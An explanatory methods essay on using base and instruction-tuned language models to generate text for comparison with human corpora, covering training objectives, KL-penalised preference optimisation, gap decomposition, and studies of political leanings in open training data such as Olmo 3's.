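# Base models and instruction-tuned models as sources of text for comparison with human corpora

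## What base models and instruction-tuned models are trained to write

A large language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one. Tokens are mostly words or parts of words. Developers train these models in two broad phases. The first produces a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The second, post-training, turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and answers as an assistant. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are instruction-tuned.

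Researchers who compare the style or values expressed in machine and human text have to choose a model to generate the machine text. Base models and instruction-tuned models respond quite differently to the same prompt.

Take a passage from a memoir that Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, use as an example. The writer recalls that "Hope so!" used to be a stock reply to encouragement, a sort of apology in advance. The opening breaks off in mid-sentence, after "I'd feel the urge". In the book the sentence goes on "to put it in" whenever the writer could not be sure that something would happen. A continuation by Llama, a model from Meta, runs "to dismiss it too" and stays with the same hesitant self-examination. One by GPT-4.5, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, moves quickly to "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and to a husband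 named Derek who has caught the virus. The three linguists judge the Llama text very close to the original in style and find that GPT-4.5 exaggerated some of its features, descriptive adjectives above all. (They tested a base and an instruction-tuned Llama, and their table does not specify which one wrote this text.)

The researchers had to tell GPT-4.5 to continue the memoir, whereas their base models needed only the opening. Instruction-tuned models that received the bare text tended to treat it as a task and summarise it, answer questions in it, or assess it. For the passage on hope, that might mean a paragraph on how the writer's view of hope has changed. So the researchers added an instruction that began "Please continue the text in the same manner and style". *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) reports that even then the models often began with a preamble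 such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style:", which the researchers had to remove.

A human reference corpus is the collection of human-written texts with which a researcher compares machine text. In this set-up, it was BE21, a corpus of 500 samples of contemporary British English from many genres. A continuation prompt is the opening of a human text, given to a model to continue. Here it was the first 500 words of each sample, and the remaining 1,500 or so were the human text for comparison.

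A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or researcher places before a conversation, can change how often a model refuses. With the short instruction to continue, GPT-3.5-turbo refused none of the English samples at the researchers' higher randomness setting, but with ChatGPT's own long system prompt it refused 7 percent.

A matched pair consists of a base model and the instruction-tuned model that its developer made from it, such as the two versions of Llama 3.1 405B in this study. Because the two models share their early training, a difference between their texts suggests an effect of post-training, provided that the prompts are the same. In this study, the prompts differed slightly because only the instruction-tuned version received a system prompt. The term "generator" therefore refers here to a model together with its prompt and sampling settings.

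### Next-token training

During its first phase of training, a model processes real texts one position at a time. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure looks up the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

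Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, $N$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the average loss.

This should make a model write with the variety of its training text, rather than settle on the likeliest continuation, because the loss is logarithmic. Suppose that after a certain kind of opening, such as the first lines of an opinion column on immigration, 40 percent of the passages in the training data support more immigration, 20 percent are neutral and 40 percent oppose it. If the whole choice is treated as a single prediction, a model that predicts 40, 20 and 40 percent has an average loss of 1.05, the lowest possible. A model that gives the three equal probability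 has a loss of 1.10. One that puts 80 percent on support and 10 percent on each of the others has a loss of 1.47, because its loss is high whenever the passage is neutral or opposed.

This holds in general. The expected loss is the sum of two terms: the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data. The KL divergence of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is

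$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

and it is zero only when the two are identical. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, accordingly describe ordinary supervised training as minimising the divergence between a model and the distribution of its training set. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it, so a model that had every one of these right would also produce passages in the right proportions.

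No real model gets all of these probabilities right, because most openings occur only once in the training data and the model has to generalise from similar ones. It approximates the conditional distribution of its training mixture, which consists of web pages, papers, code and books in proportions that the developer chose. The 40 percent in the example is a share of passages, and the loss does not tie it to a share of people. Many developers also run a late stage called mid-training on selected and partly synthetic data before they release a model as "base".

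Sampling temperature adjusts the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. The logarithm of each token's probability is divided by the temperature, so a setting of 1 leaves the probabilities as trained, a lower one sharpens them and a higher one flattens them. If a single token settled the choice between the three kinds of column, a temperature of 0.5 would turn 40, 20 and 40 percent into about 44, 11 and 44. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token. In the Czech linguists' corpora, models tended to drift away from the opening at temperature 1, while at 0 some fell into loops, including davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model. Only temperature 1 samples from the trained distribution, and the drift is part of that distribution.

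### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants. Usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. An SFT model is therefore still an imitator, but it now imitates the people or models that wrote the example answers.

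*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on their answers to some 13,000 prompts. If the example answers to political questions are mostly balanced overviews, the model will tend to write balanced overviews too. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in controlled experiments, reported in *Value Drifts*, that this stage of training generally sets the values a model expresses.

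The next stage is preference optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. They used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Then they had the SFT model answer another 31,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning (RL) to make high-scoring answers more likely. They acknowledge that the preferences were mostly those of their labellers and of the researchers who instructed them.

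To get from rankings to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Equal rewards give 50 percent. A reward gap of 1 gives 73 percent.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the paper shows that it pursues the same objective as the older method. Newer pipelines often use several of these techniques in a row. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model family from end to end. The family's instruction-tuned versions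 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that included rewards for answers that can be checked automatically, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

A model that training pushed only towards high reward would end up writing nothing but its highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would not prevent it. The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. Training then maximises

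$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a possible answer, $r(x,y)$ the reward for that answer, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen reference model from which it started, and $\beta$ a positive number that sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution:

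$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the objective can be rearranged into $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

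In the earlier example of columns on immigration, the reference is the base model, which writes support, neutral and oppose passages 40, 20 and 40 percent of the time. If neutral passages get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then support and oppose each keep their weight of 0.40, since $\exp(0) = 1$. The weight of neutral rises from 0.20 to $0.20 \times \exp(2) \approx 0.20 \times 7.39 \approx 1.48$. Dividing by the total weight of 2.28 gives about 18 percent support, 65 percent neutral and 18 percent oppose (the total is 101 because of rounding).

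The reweighted model is the best compromise, with an average reward of 0.41 after the penalty. A model that stayed at 40, 20 and 40 would have an average reward of 0.20 and no penalty. One that wrote only neutral passages would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, which leaves about 0.20.

Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 1 means that raters pick the neutral passage in 73 percent of pairs. This clear but not unanimous preference raises the share of neutral text in the output from a fifth to almost two thirds. The share also depends on $\beta$. It would be 40 percent with $\beta$ at 1 and 93 percent with $\beta$ at 0.25.

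Passages with equal rewards keep their old ratio. If the base model had written 50 percent support and 30 percent oppose, post-training would have reduced these to about 22 and 13 percent, keeping the five-to-three ratio. In this ideal case, post-training preserves the balance between the two sides but sharply reduces the overall amount of opinion, so a researcher who measured only the share of neutral passages would learn mostly about the reward. The same shift occurs even if the reward doesn't concern opinions, as when raters like careful, qualified prose and neutral passages contain more of it.

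The formula gives the maximum of an objective, which real training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats their result as only suggestive of what happens in practice, and adds that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the common update rules also limit training, because they stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved by about 20 percent in a single step.

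Developers also disagree on the penalty. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the reinforcement learning in the post-training of a small OLMo 2 model, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Taken at face value, that would let a reward gap of 1 multiply the odds of an answer by $\exp(100)$, so the penalty would barely constrain the model. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. When the objective does so little to keep a model near its starting point, the length of training and the size of the updates presumably determine how much of the earlier variety survives.

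The toy case also leaves out supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the standard recipe the reference model is the SFT model, so the 40, 20 and 40 percent should describe text after fine-tuning. A base model with those shares may have quite different ones by the time preference optimisation starts. Comparing a base model with its finished counterpart therefore measures the combined effect of both stages. To separate them, a researcher needs the SFT model, which most developers don't release, though the Olmo 3 team has.

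## Choosing the generator that fits the research question

Suppose a researcher finds far fewer passages endorsing tradition in a chatbot's answers than in newspaper columns. The training text may contain little praise of tradition, or it may contain plenty but the model never learned to write such columns well. The assistant may imitate columnists badly, or it may be able to imitate them well when asked but write differently for its users. The public may also have lost interest in tradition, and the model may reflect that. Testing each explanation is a separate research question that needs its own generator, prompt and human reference corpus.

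| Question | Generator and prompt | Human reference | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the training text contain? | None if the data is public: classify a random sample of documents. Otherwise a base model gives indirect evidence. | The training documents themselves | 27 percent of the base model's passages endorse tradition, so 27 percent of the documents do. |
| What has the pretrained model learned to write? | Base model, continuation prompt, temperature 1 | The rest of the same human texts | The model holds these views, or the assistant built on it will express them. |
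| How well does an assistant imitate human writing when asked? | Instruction-tuned model, same openings plus an instruction to continue | The rest of the same human texts | Language models cannot write like people, or the assistant writes this way for its users. |
| What does a deployed assistant express in ordinary use? | The deployed assistant with its system prompt, answering requests like those of its users | People's answers to similar requests | The training text has the same slant. |
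| What does a human population think? | A survey. As a substitute, a model that simulates respondents or predicts percentages | A representative survey with the same questions | The share of passages, human or generated, equals the share of people. |

### What each kind of text is evidence of

Where the training data is public, researchers can sample it directly instead of generating text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 474,000 English documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data and 145,000 from its supervised fine-tuning data, and used two language models to classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining data, 3.84 percent of documents were left-leaning and 2.17 percent right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. Both shares were lower in the fine-tuning data, at 2.27 and 0.36 percent,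 but the ratio rose to 6.28 to 1.

A claim about "the training data" therefore has to specify the training stage. The fine-tuning ratio is less certain than the pretraining ratio, because the classifier was checked on news articles and on web documents from the pretraining data, which look quite unlike fine-tuning dialogues.

A base model's continuations show what it has learned to write, and they are not answers even when they look like them. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) make this argument about tests of reasoning. A good textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model given an exam question may continue with "C. The answer is incorrect because...". A researcher who extracts only the "C" will record a model error, although the full continuation is sensible.

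Chan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 13 base models. One prompt read "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and most models completed it with "Sam made dinner", which follows logically. When the second sentence was "Sam made dinner", most models wrote "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. In both cases, these models supplied the name that had appeared only once and the phrase that followed it. The researchers conclude that neither the valid nor the invalid answers are evidence about the models' logic.

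The values a base model expresses can also depend on the opening it is given. If it continues "Is it important to keep up traditions? Answer:" with "Yes", it has produced a likely next word for a document of that kind. After an opening from another sort of web page, it may write "No". A researcher can estimate how often each stance follows a given set of openings, so the choice of openings matters a great deal.

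Some base models' training data also contains synthetic text. *Information Capacity* (2025), which measures how well language models compress text, notes that this text can include instruction data. Chan and colleagues concede that this makes the boundary fuzzy, but reply that pretraining data still contains faulty answers that nobody has tried to remove, whereas developers select post-training data for good ones. This is a reasonable defence of their point about reasoning, but it doesn't help someone who wants a base model to stand in for human writing.

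A model's label can also be misleading. In one comparison in their style benchmark, Milička and colleagues treat the completion version of GPT-3.5 as a base model, but in their description of the corpora they describe it as an instruction-tuned model that accepts bare text.

An instruction-tuned model is a poor substitute when no true base model is available. *Information Capacity* found that post-training makes models worse at predicting the next token of plain text, which is the ability the researcher wants to study. Instruction-tuned continuations instead show how well an assistant imitates human writing on request. In the style benchmark, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. An instruction-tuned model failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of those texts clustered around nearly the same style scores. This failure is evidence about one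 assistant under one instruction and does not show that language models cannot match human style, since a base model came closer with the same openings.

Such continuations also don't show what an assistant writes in ordinary use. Milička and colleagues came closer to ordinary use when they tried the ChatGPT system prompt on GPT-3.5, but that prompt contains no request to continue a text, so they had to add one. When they put the request before the passage, they got about half the intended amount of text and many refusals, and they eventually put it after the passage. The output is still a continuation of somebody else's text. To study ordinary use, a researcher needs the kind of requests that users send, such as questions about a family quarrel or a draft of a wedding speech. The human corpus has to change as well, for instance to advice columns or forum replies.

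A survey is the right way to measure a population's opinions, because people who write for publication differ from people who don't, and prolific authors contribute many passages. A model's output does not measure what people think, but if a survey is impossible and a model has to stand in, the choice of model depends on the kind of output needed. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found base models better at simulating individual respondents and instruction-tuned models generally better at predicting the percentages directly. Their human data came from a September 2019 survey, while the models' training text ran into 2024 and 2025, so some of the error may be due to changes in opinion. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every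 direct comparison.

### Splitting the gap into three steps

A researcher who collects text under several of these conditions can work out where a difference between people and an assistant arises. Let $H$ be the share of human passages that endorse tradition, $B$ the share among a base model's continuations, $I$ the share among the instruction-tuned model's continuations of the same openings, and $A$ the share among the assistant's answers to ordinary requests. Then

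$$H - A = (H - B) + (B - I) + (I - A)$$

In an invented example, the four shares are 30, 27, 18 and 8 percent. The 22-point gap between the first and last splits into successive differences of 3, 9 and 10 points.

The base-model step is the 3-point difference between human text and base continuations. It can come from a training mixture unlike the reference corpus, from imperfect learning, or from drift in long continuations.

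The 9-point difference between the two sets of continuations comes from post-training. Both models perform the same task, although the instruction-tuned model's prompt usually also includes an instruction to continue the text.

The request step accounts for the last 10 points. The model is the same, but the assistant now answers a question instead of continuing a column, probably at a different length and in a different genre. People also write differently when they answer questions, so this step need not reflect anything peculiar to AI. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 15 percent of people's answers to the same requests endorse tradition. The gap between people and the assistant on that task would then be 7 points. A researcher who compared newspaper columns with chatbot answers would have reported a gap of 22 points and might have attributed all of it to "alignment".

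With 500 coded passages in each condition, treated as independent samples, the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 points for the base-model step, 5 for the post-training step and 4 for the request step. The researcher could be fairly sure that post-training and the change of task mattered, but could not tell whether the base model differed from the human columns. Reducing the margin for the base-model step to 3 points would take about 1,700 passages per condition.

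Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared human texts with continuations from matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They gave the models openings from scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles, and kept only continuations whose length was within 20 percent of the human original. They then measured the length of the stretches each text shared word for word with a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five genres, the human texts had the most overlap, the base continuations less, and the instruction-tuned continuations the least. The difference was smallest for opinion pieces.

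Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 9.2 percent of the base continuations and 98.5 percent of the instruction-tuned ones, so on this measure post-training introduces most of what makes machine text recognisable. Before this test, the base continuations were filtered for broken text and the remainder were ranked by an assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This was sensible, since the detectors might otherwise have reacted to broken text. In a study of values, it would be riskier because an instruction-tuned model would help choose the base passages, and some effects of post-training could then be attributed to the base model.

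### Shifts that cancel

The two steps can also change a result in opposite directions. In a second invented example, 30 percent of the human passages endorse tradition, compared with 40 percent of the base continuations and 30 percent of the instruction-tuned ones. The base-model step raises the share by 10 points, and the post-training step lowers it by 10. Perhaps the training mixture contained many religious and local-history sites, and raters later preferred a more detached tone.

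A study that used only the instruction-tuned model would report no difference from human text. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that the model had learned the human distribution faithfully and that post-training had not changed it. A study that used only the base model would report that machine text is more traditional than human text. Both measurements would be correct. The agreement in the first study is also fragile, because it depends on two unrelated effects happening to cancel out. If the developer changed its preference data for the next version, the difference would appear with no obvious cause.

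In one small comparison, post-training reduced features that the base model showed. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) examines em dashes and Markdown formatting, which many readers take as signs of AI writing. In the study, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote on ten essay topics. The base model produced 28 Markdown features and the instruction-tuned model 5. The base model also produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the instruction-tuned model none. Four em dashes are too few to support a conclusion, and this is one small model, but the result goes against the common assumption that post-training always adds to whatever makes machine text distinctive.

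Opposite changes in different genres can also cancel out. When Milička and colleagues compared the completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5, the differences clearly depended on genre. If post-training lowered the share of traditional passages in opinion columns and raised it in obituaries, an average over the whole corpus could show no change. The researcher should therefore calculate the steps for each genre before pooling them.

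### Why the steps have no fixed size

The parts of the decomposition always add up to the total, which makes it look more exact than it is. It goes from human text to assistant answer by changing the model first and the request second, and a different sequence of steps can give different numbers.

Economists know this problem from studies of wages, where they try to divide a pay gap between, say, differences in people's qualifications and differences in what those qualifications earn. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, sets out the case of two factors. Here the factors are the model (0 for base, 1 for instruction-tuned) and the prompt (0 for continuation, 1 for ordinary request). If $f_{10}$ is the share for the instruction-tuned model with a continuation prompt, and so on, then

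$$f_{11} - f_{00} = (f_{10} - f_{00}) + (f_{01} - f_{00}) + (f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00})$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing only the model, and the second is the effect of changing only the prompt. The third is the interaction, the part of the total that appears only when both change.

The first invented example gives three of the four values: $f_{00} = 27$, $f_{10} = 18$ and $f_{11} = 8$. The fourth, $f_{01}$, is the share that a base model would produce in response to ordinary requests. Suppose it is 24. Changing only the model lowers the share by 9 points, changing only the prompt lowers it by 3, and the interaction accounts for the other 7 of the 19 points between 27 and 8. A researcher who changes the model first would attribute 9 points to post-training and 10 to the request, while one who changes the request first would attribute 3 to the request and 16 to post-training.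 Neither order is more correct, and Biewen proves that the order does not affect the attribution only when all interaction effects are zero.

They are unlikely to be zero here, because post-training teaches a model to respond to particular kinds of prompt. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the format of the request. Instruction-tuned models normally receive a request inside a chat template, a layout with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The researchers compared this layout with the bare request, and measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between ten answers to the same prompt, calculated from numerical representations of the sentences. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one story-completion task, diversity was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Plain-text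 labels for "user" and "assistant" were enough to reduce diversity. The pattern held for five models on most of the nine tasks.

If a researcher gives a base model bare text and sends the instruction-tuned model the same text through a chat template, the measured effect of post-training will include the effect of the template. This is defensible, since the template presumably has its effect only because of post-training. But the same instruction-tuned model might have scored closer to the base model with a different prompt layout.

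One partial remedy is to add a condition. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B with those of its instruction-tuned version when a user states an opinion. Because the base model needed differently worded questions, the researchers also ran the instruction-tuned model with the new wording, still inside its chat template. This let them rule out wording as the cause of any remaining difference. A study of values could similarly run the instruction-tuned model with and without its template.

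The missing value, $f_{01}$, is a harder problem because a base model has no exact equivalent of an assistant conversation, and its training text normally lacks the markers in a chat template. A researcher can present the request as a letter to an advice column, a forum post, an interview or the transcript of a chat with an AI system, but each format implies a different kind of writer. Grief-Albert and colleagues used an interview format for their base models and told the instruction-tuned models to simulate a survey participant.

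Suppose that the 24 percent in the invented example came from the advice-column version, and that a chatbot transcript gives 12 percent because the training text contains many such transcripts. If the researcher changes the request first, post-training accounts for 4 points instead of 16, even though neither model has changed. The interaction also changes sign, from lowering the share by 7 points to raising it by 5.

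Post-training has several stages, and how much each one changes diversity depends on what came before it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity of meaning after each stage of Olmo 3's training. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
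|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed 4 points from the Think model and 23 from the other version. Karouzos and colleagues explain that fine-tuning had already narrowed the Think model so much that DPO had little left to remove. The two versions also used different data for DPO, so the earlier narrowing may not be the whole reason. Either way, a researcher who used DPO's effect on one version to estimate its effect on the other would be badly wrong.

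It is therefore safer to publish the shares for every condition than to state what percentage of the gap post-training "explains". Readers can then calculate the steps in whichever order they like. Often the base-model condition will be missing because developers do not release the base versions of frontier models, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note. The base-model and post-training steps then merge into one, which would be 12 points in the first invented example and zero in the second.

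## Using base-model text to infer what training text contains

In the invented example of newspaper columns, 27 percent of a base model's continuations endorsed tradition. This does not imply that about 27 percent of the training text does too, even though next-token training rewards a model for matching its data. Every opening came from a column, and a web corpus consists mostly of other things, such as product pages, match reports and recipes.

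Suppose that columns make up 1 percent of the training documents and that 27 percent of them endorse tradition, compared with 0.5 percent of everything else. The share in the corpus is then

$$0.01 \times 0.27 + 0.99 \times 0.005 \approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8 percent. A perfect model would still endorse tradition 27 percent of the time when it continued columns. In general, if $x$ is an opening and $s$ a stance, the two quantities are

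$$\text{share in corpus} = \sum_x P(x)\,P(s \mid x) \qquad \text{share in sample} = \sum_x Q(x)\,p_\theta(s \mid x)$$

where $P$ is the training mixture, $Q$ is the researcher's selection of openings and $p_\theta$ is the model. To get from the sample to the corpus, the researcher needs openings in the same proportions as in the training data and a model that has learned how texts continue after each of them.

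One way to avoid choosing openings is to give the model only the marker that begins a new document and let it write. In principle, these completions match the proportions of the training mixture, which can differ a lot from the collection of documents behind it. If the developer trained on every encyclopedia article four times and on every forum post once, the ratio of encyclopedia articles to forum posts in the model's output will be four times the ratio in the collection. Errors also build up, because a model that starts on the wrong kind of document tends to continue with it.

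### Counting documents directly

Counting documents in public training data avoids these problems. Ceron and colleagues examined Olmo 3's mid-training and DPO data, in addition to the two training stages whose left-right ratios appeared earlier. They also examined the pretraining corpora of two other open models, Falcon 2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI).

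The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples with a method called reservoir sampling. For Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, the program keeps the first 500,000 documents it reads. After that, it adds the document at position $n$ with probability $500{,}000/n$, replacing a random document already in the sample. Every document therefore has the same chance of being in the final sample. The researchers left out the parts of each corpus devoted to code and mathematics and removed texts in other languages, so their percentages refer only to the remaining English prose.

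The two language models that classified the documents, Qwen and Gemma, sometimes disagreed. If one labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left- or right-leaning, the document counted as left- or right-leaning. If one labeled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label counted. On news articles that human experts had rated, this procedure correctly identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so it may well understate the left-leaning share.

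It also gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral news articles. The rate for neutral web pages must be much lower, since only 6 percent of the sample from Olmo 3's main corpus received a political label. The exact rate is unknown because the researchers' test set of web documents contained no neutral ones for this task. Neutral pages outnumber political ones by more than 15 to 1, so even a 1 percent error rate on neutral pages would account for about a sixth of the political labels.

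| Training data | Stage and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Mid-training, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference optimisation, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
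| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets. Like the fine-tuning data, the DPO data contains little political text and has a lopsided ratio. That ratio is hard to interpret because DPO data includes both preferred and rejected answers, and a left-leaning answer that raters rejected would push the model the other way.

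As a check, the researchers counted documents from news outlets with a known leaning. In Dolma 3, 84.6 percent of the matching documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it looks, because their list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and they checked only documents the classifier had already labelled as political.

Still, counting documents gives a far more precise estimate than generating text. The Dolma 3 sample contained about 28,500 political documents, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of 1.73 to 1.82. If Olmo 3's base model reproduced the mixture perfectly, 1,000 free completions would include about 60 political texts, and the interval would be roughly 1.1 to 3.2, so a researcher could barely tell which side had more texts.

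### Whether models share the leanings of their data

Open data also allows a test of the inference itself, since researchers can compare a model's stances with those in its own training text. Ceron and colleagues did this for eight policy issues, including a larger welfare state and restrictive migration policy. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the researchers calculated the stance of a corpus as

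$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of supporting documents and $O$ the number of opposing ones. A corpus with 300 supporting and 100 opposing documents would score 0.5. For the models, they took 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, wrote 72 versions of each prompt, and collected 30 answers to every version.

Across the eight issues, the stances of Olmo 3's base model correlated at 0.92 with those in its pretraining data and 0.91 with those in its mid-training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the fine-tuning data, and after DPO they correlated at 0.93 with those in the DPO data. Falcon 2's stances correlated at 0.88 with those in its own corpus. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically significant because so many of its answers were invalid. Across Olmo 3's training stages, including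 post-training, its stances changed in strength but not in direction.

These high correlations are weak evidence that a model mirrors its own corpus. The four pretraining and mid-training corpora also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well. The researchers caution that the association does not establish causation. Correlation also ignores the overall level, so a model whose stances were all half as strong as those in its data would still have a correlation of 1. The results therefore support using a model's output to infer which policies the training text favours more than others, but not to infer percentages.

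Base models also answered less consistently than post-trained ones. Olmo 3's base model had no significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. Pythia leaned slightly towards restrictive migration policy, although the documents in the Pile opposed such policy on balance, so a researcher who inferred the Pile's position from Pythia's answers would have got the direction wrong. The lean may be noise, given how many answers were invalid, but a researcher without access to the corpus could not tell.

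These eight issues are broad, but a random sample contains few documents on a narrow question, such as whether lethal injection is constitutional, so a researcher has to search for those documents. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases. They searched five open corpora for topic words and the parties' names, kept documents under 4,000 words, and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each one supported the court's decision. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human annotator's (rank correlation 0.68).

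A keyword search of this kind finds relevant documents but cannot show how common a view is in the whole corpus. The researchers repeatedly left out a random fifth of the documents and found that the results were stable, so the results do not depend on a few documents. However, other keywords might have found different documents.

The cases came from a survey in which at least 1,500 Americans gave their views on each decision, so the researchers could compare models with people as well as with documents. One question was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. The court ruled that they could not, and 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed. Eight models answered each question 30 times.

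Two versions of an early OLMo model, trained on the Dolma corpus, had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with documents in that corpus and no significant correlation with the survey respondents. Most of the other models did not match the respondents either. The result for Llama 3 70B was less clear, because its correlations with a corpus similar to its training data (0.53) and with Democrats (0.48) did not differ significantly.

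All eight models were instruction-tuned, so the study tests whether an assistant's answers still resemble pretraining text and provides no direct evidence about base models. Similarity between corpora is again a problem, because GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data is secret, also correlated significantly with three of the open corpora. The models may all reflect leanings that are common to English web text.

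Xu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the OLMo models and their post-training data. But their search found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in the supervised fine-tuning data and only 10 in the preference data. At the usual 5 percent level, a correlation is significant only if it exceeds about 0.51 with 15 cases, or about 0.63 with 10. Even a relationship as strong as the one with Dolma could therefore have gone undetected in the preference data. The null result is weak evidence that post-training data doesn't matter, especially as Ceron and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.96 for Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, using a large sample and broader issues.

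### Regenerating known texts

The inference usually starts from a model's prose, so a closer test than a questionnaire is to have a model write new versions of texts from a known source, given their openings, and compare them with the originals. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) did this in *Domain Regeneration* for about 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, 600,000 news articles and 600,000 threads from "Explain Like I'm 5", a forum where people ask for simple explanations. They gave the models the first 256 words of each Wikipedia article, the first 180 words of each news article, and only the title of each forum thread.

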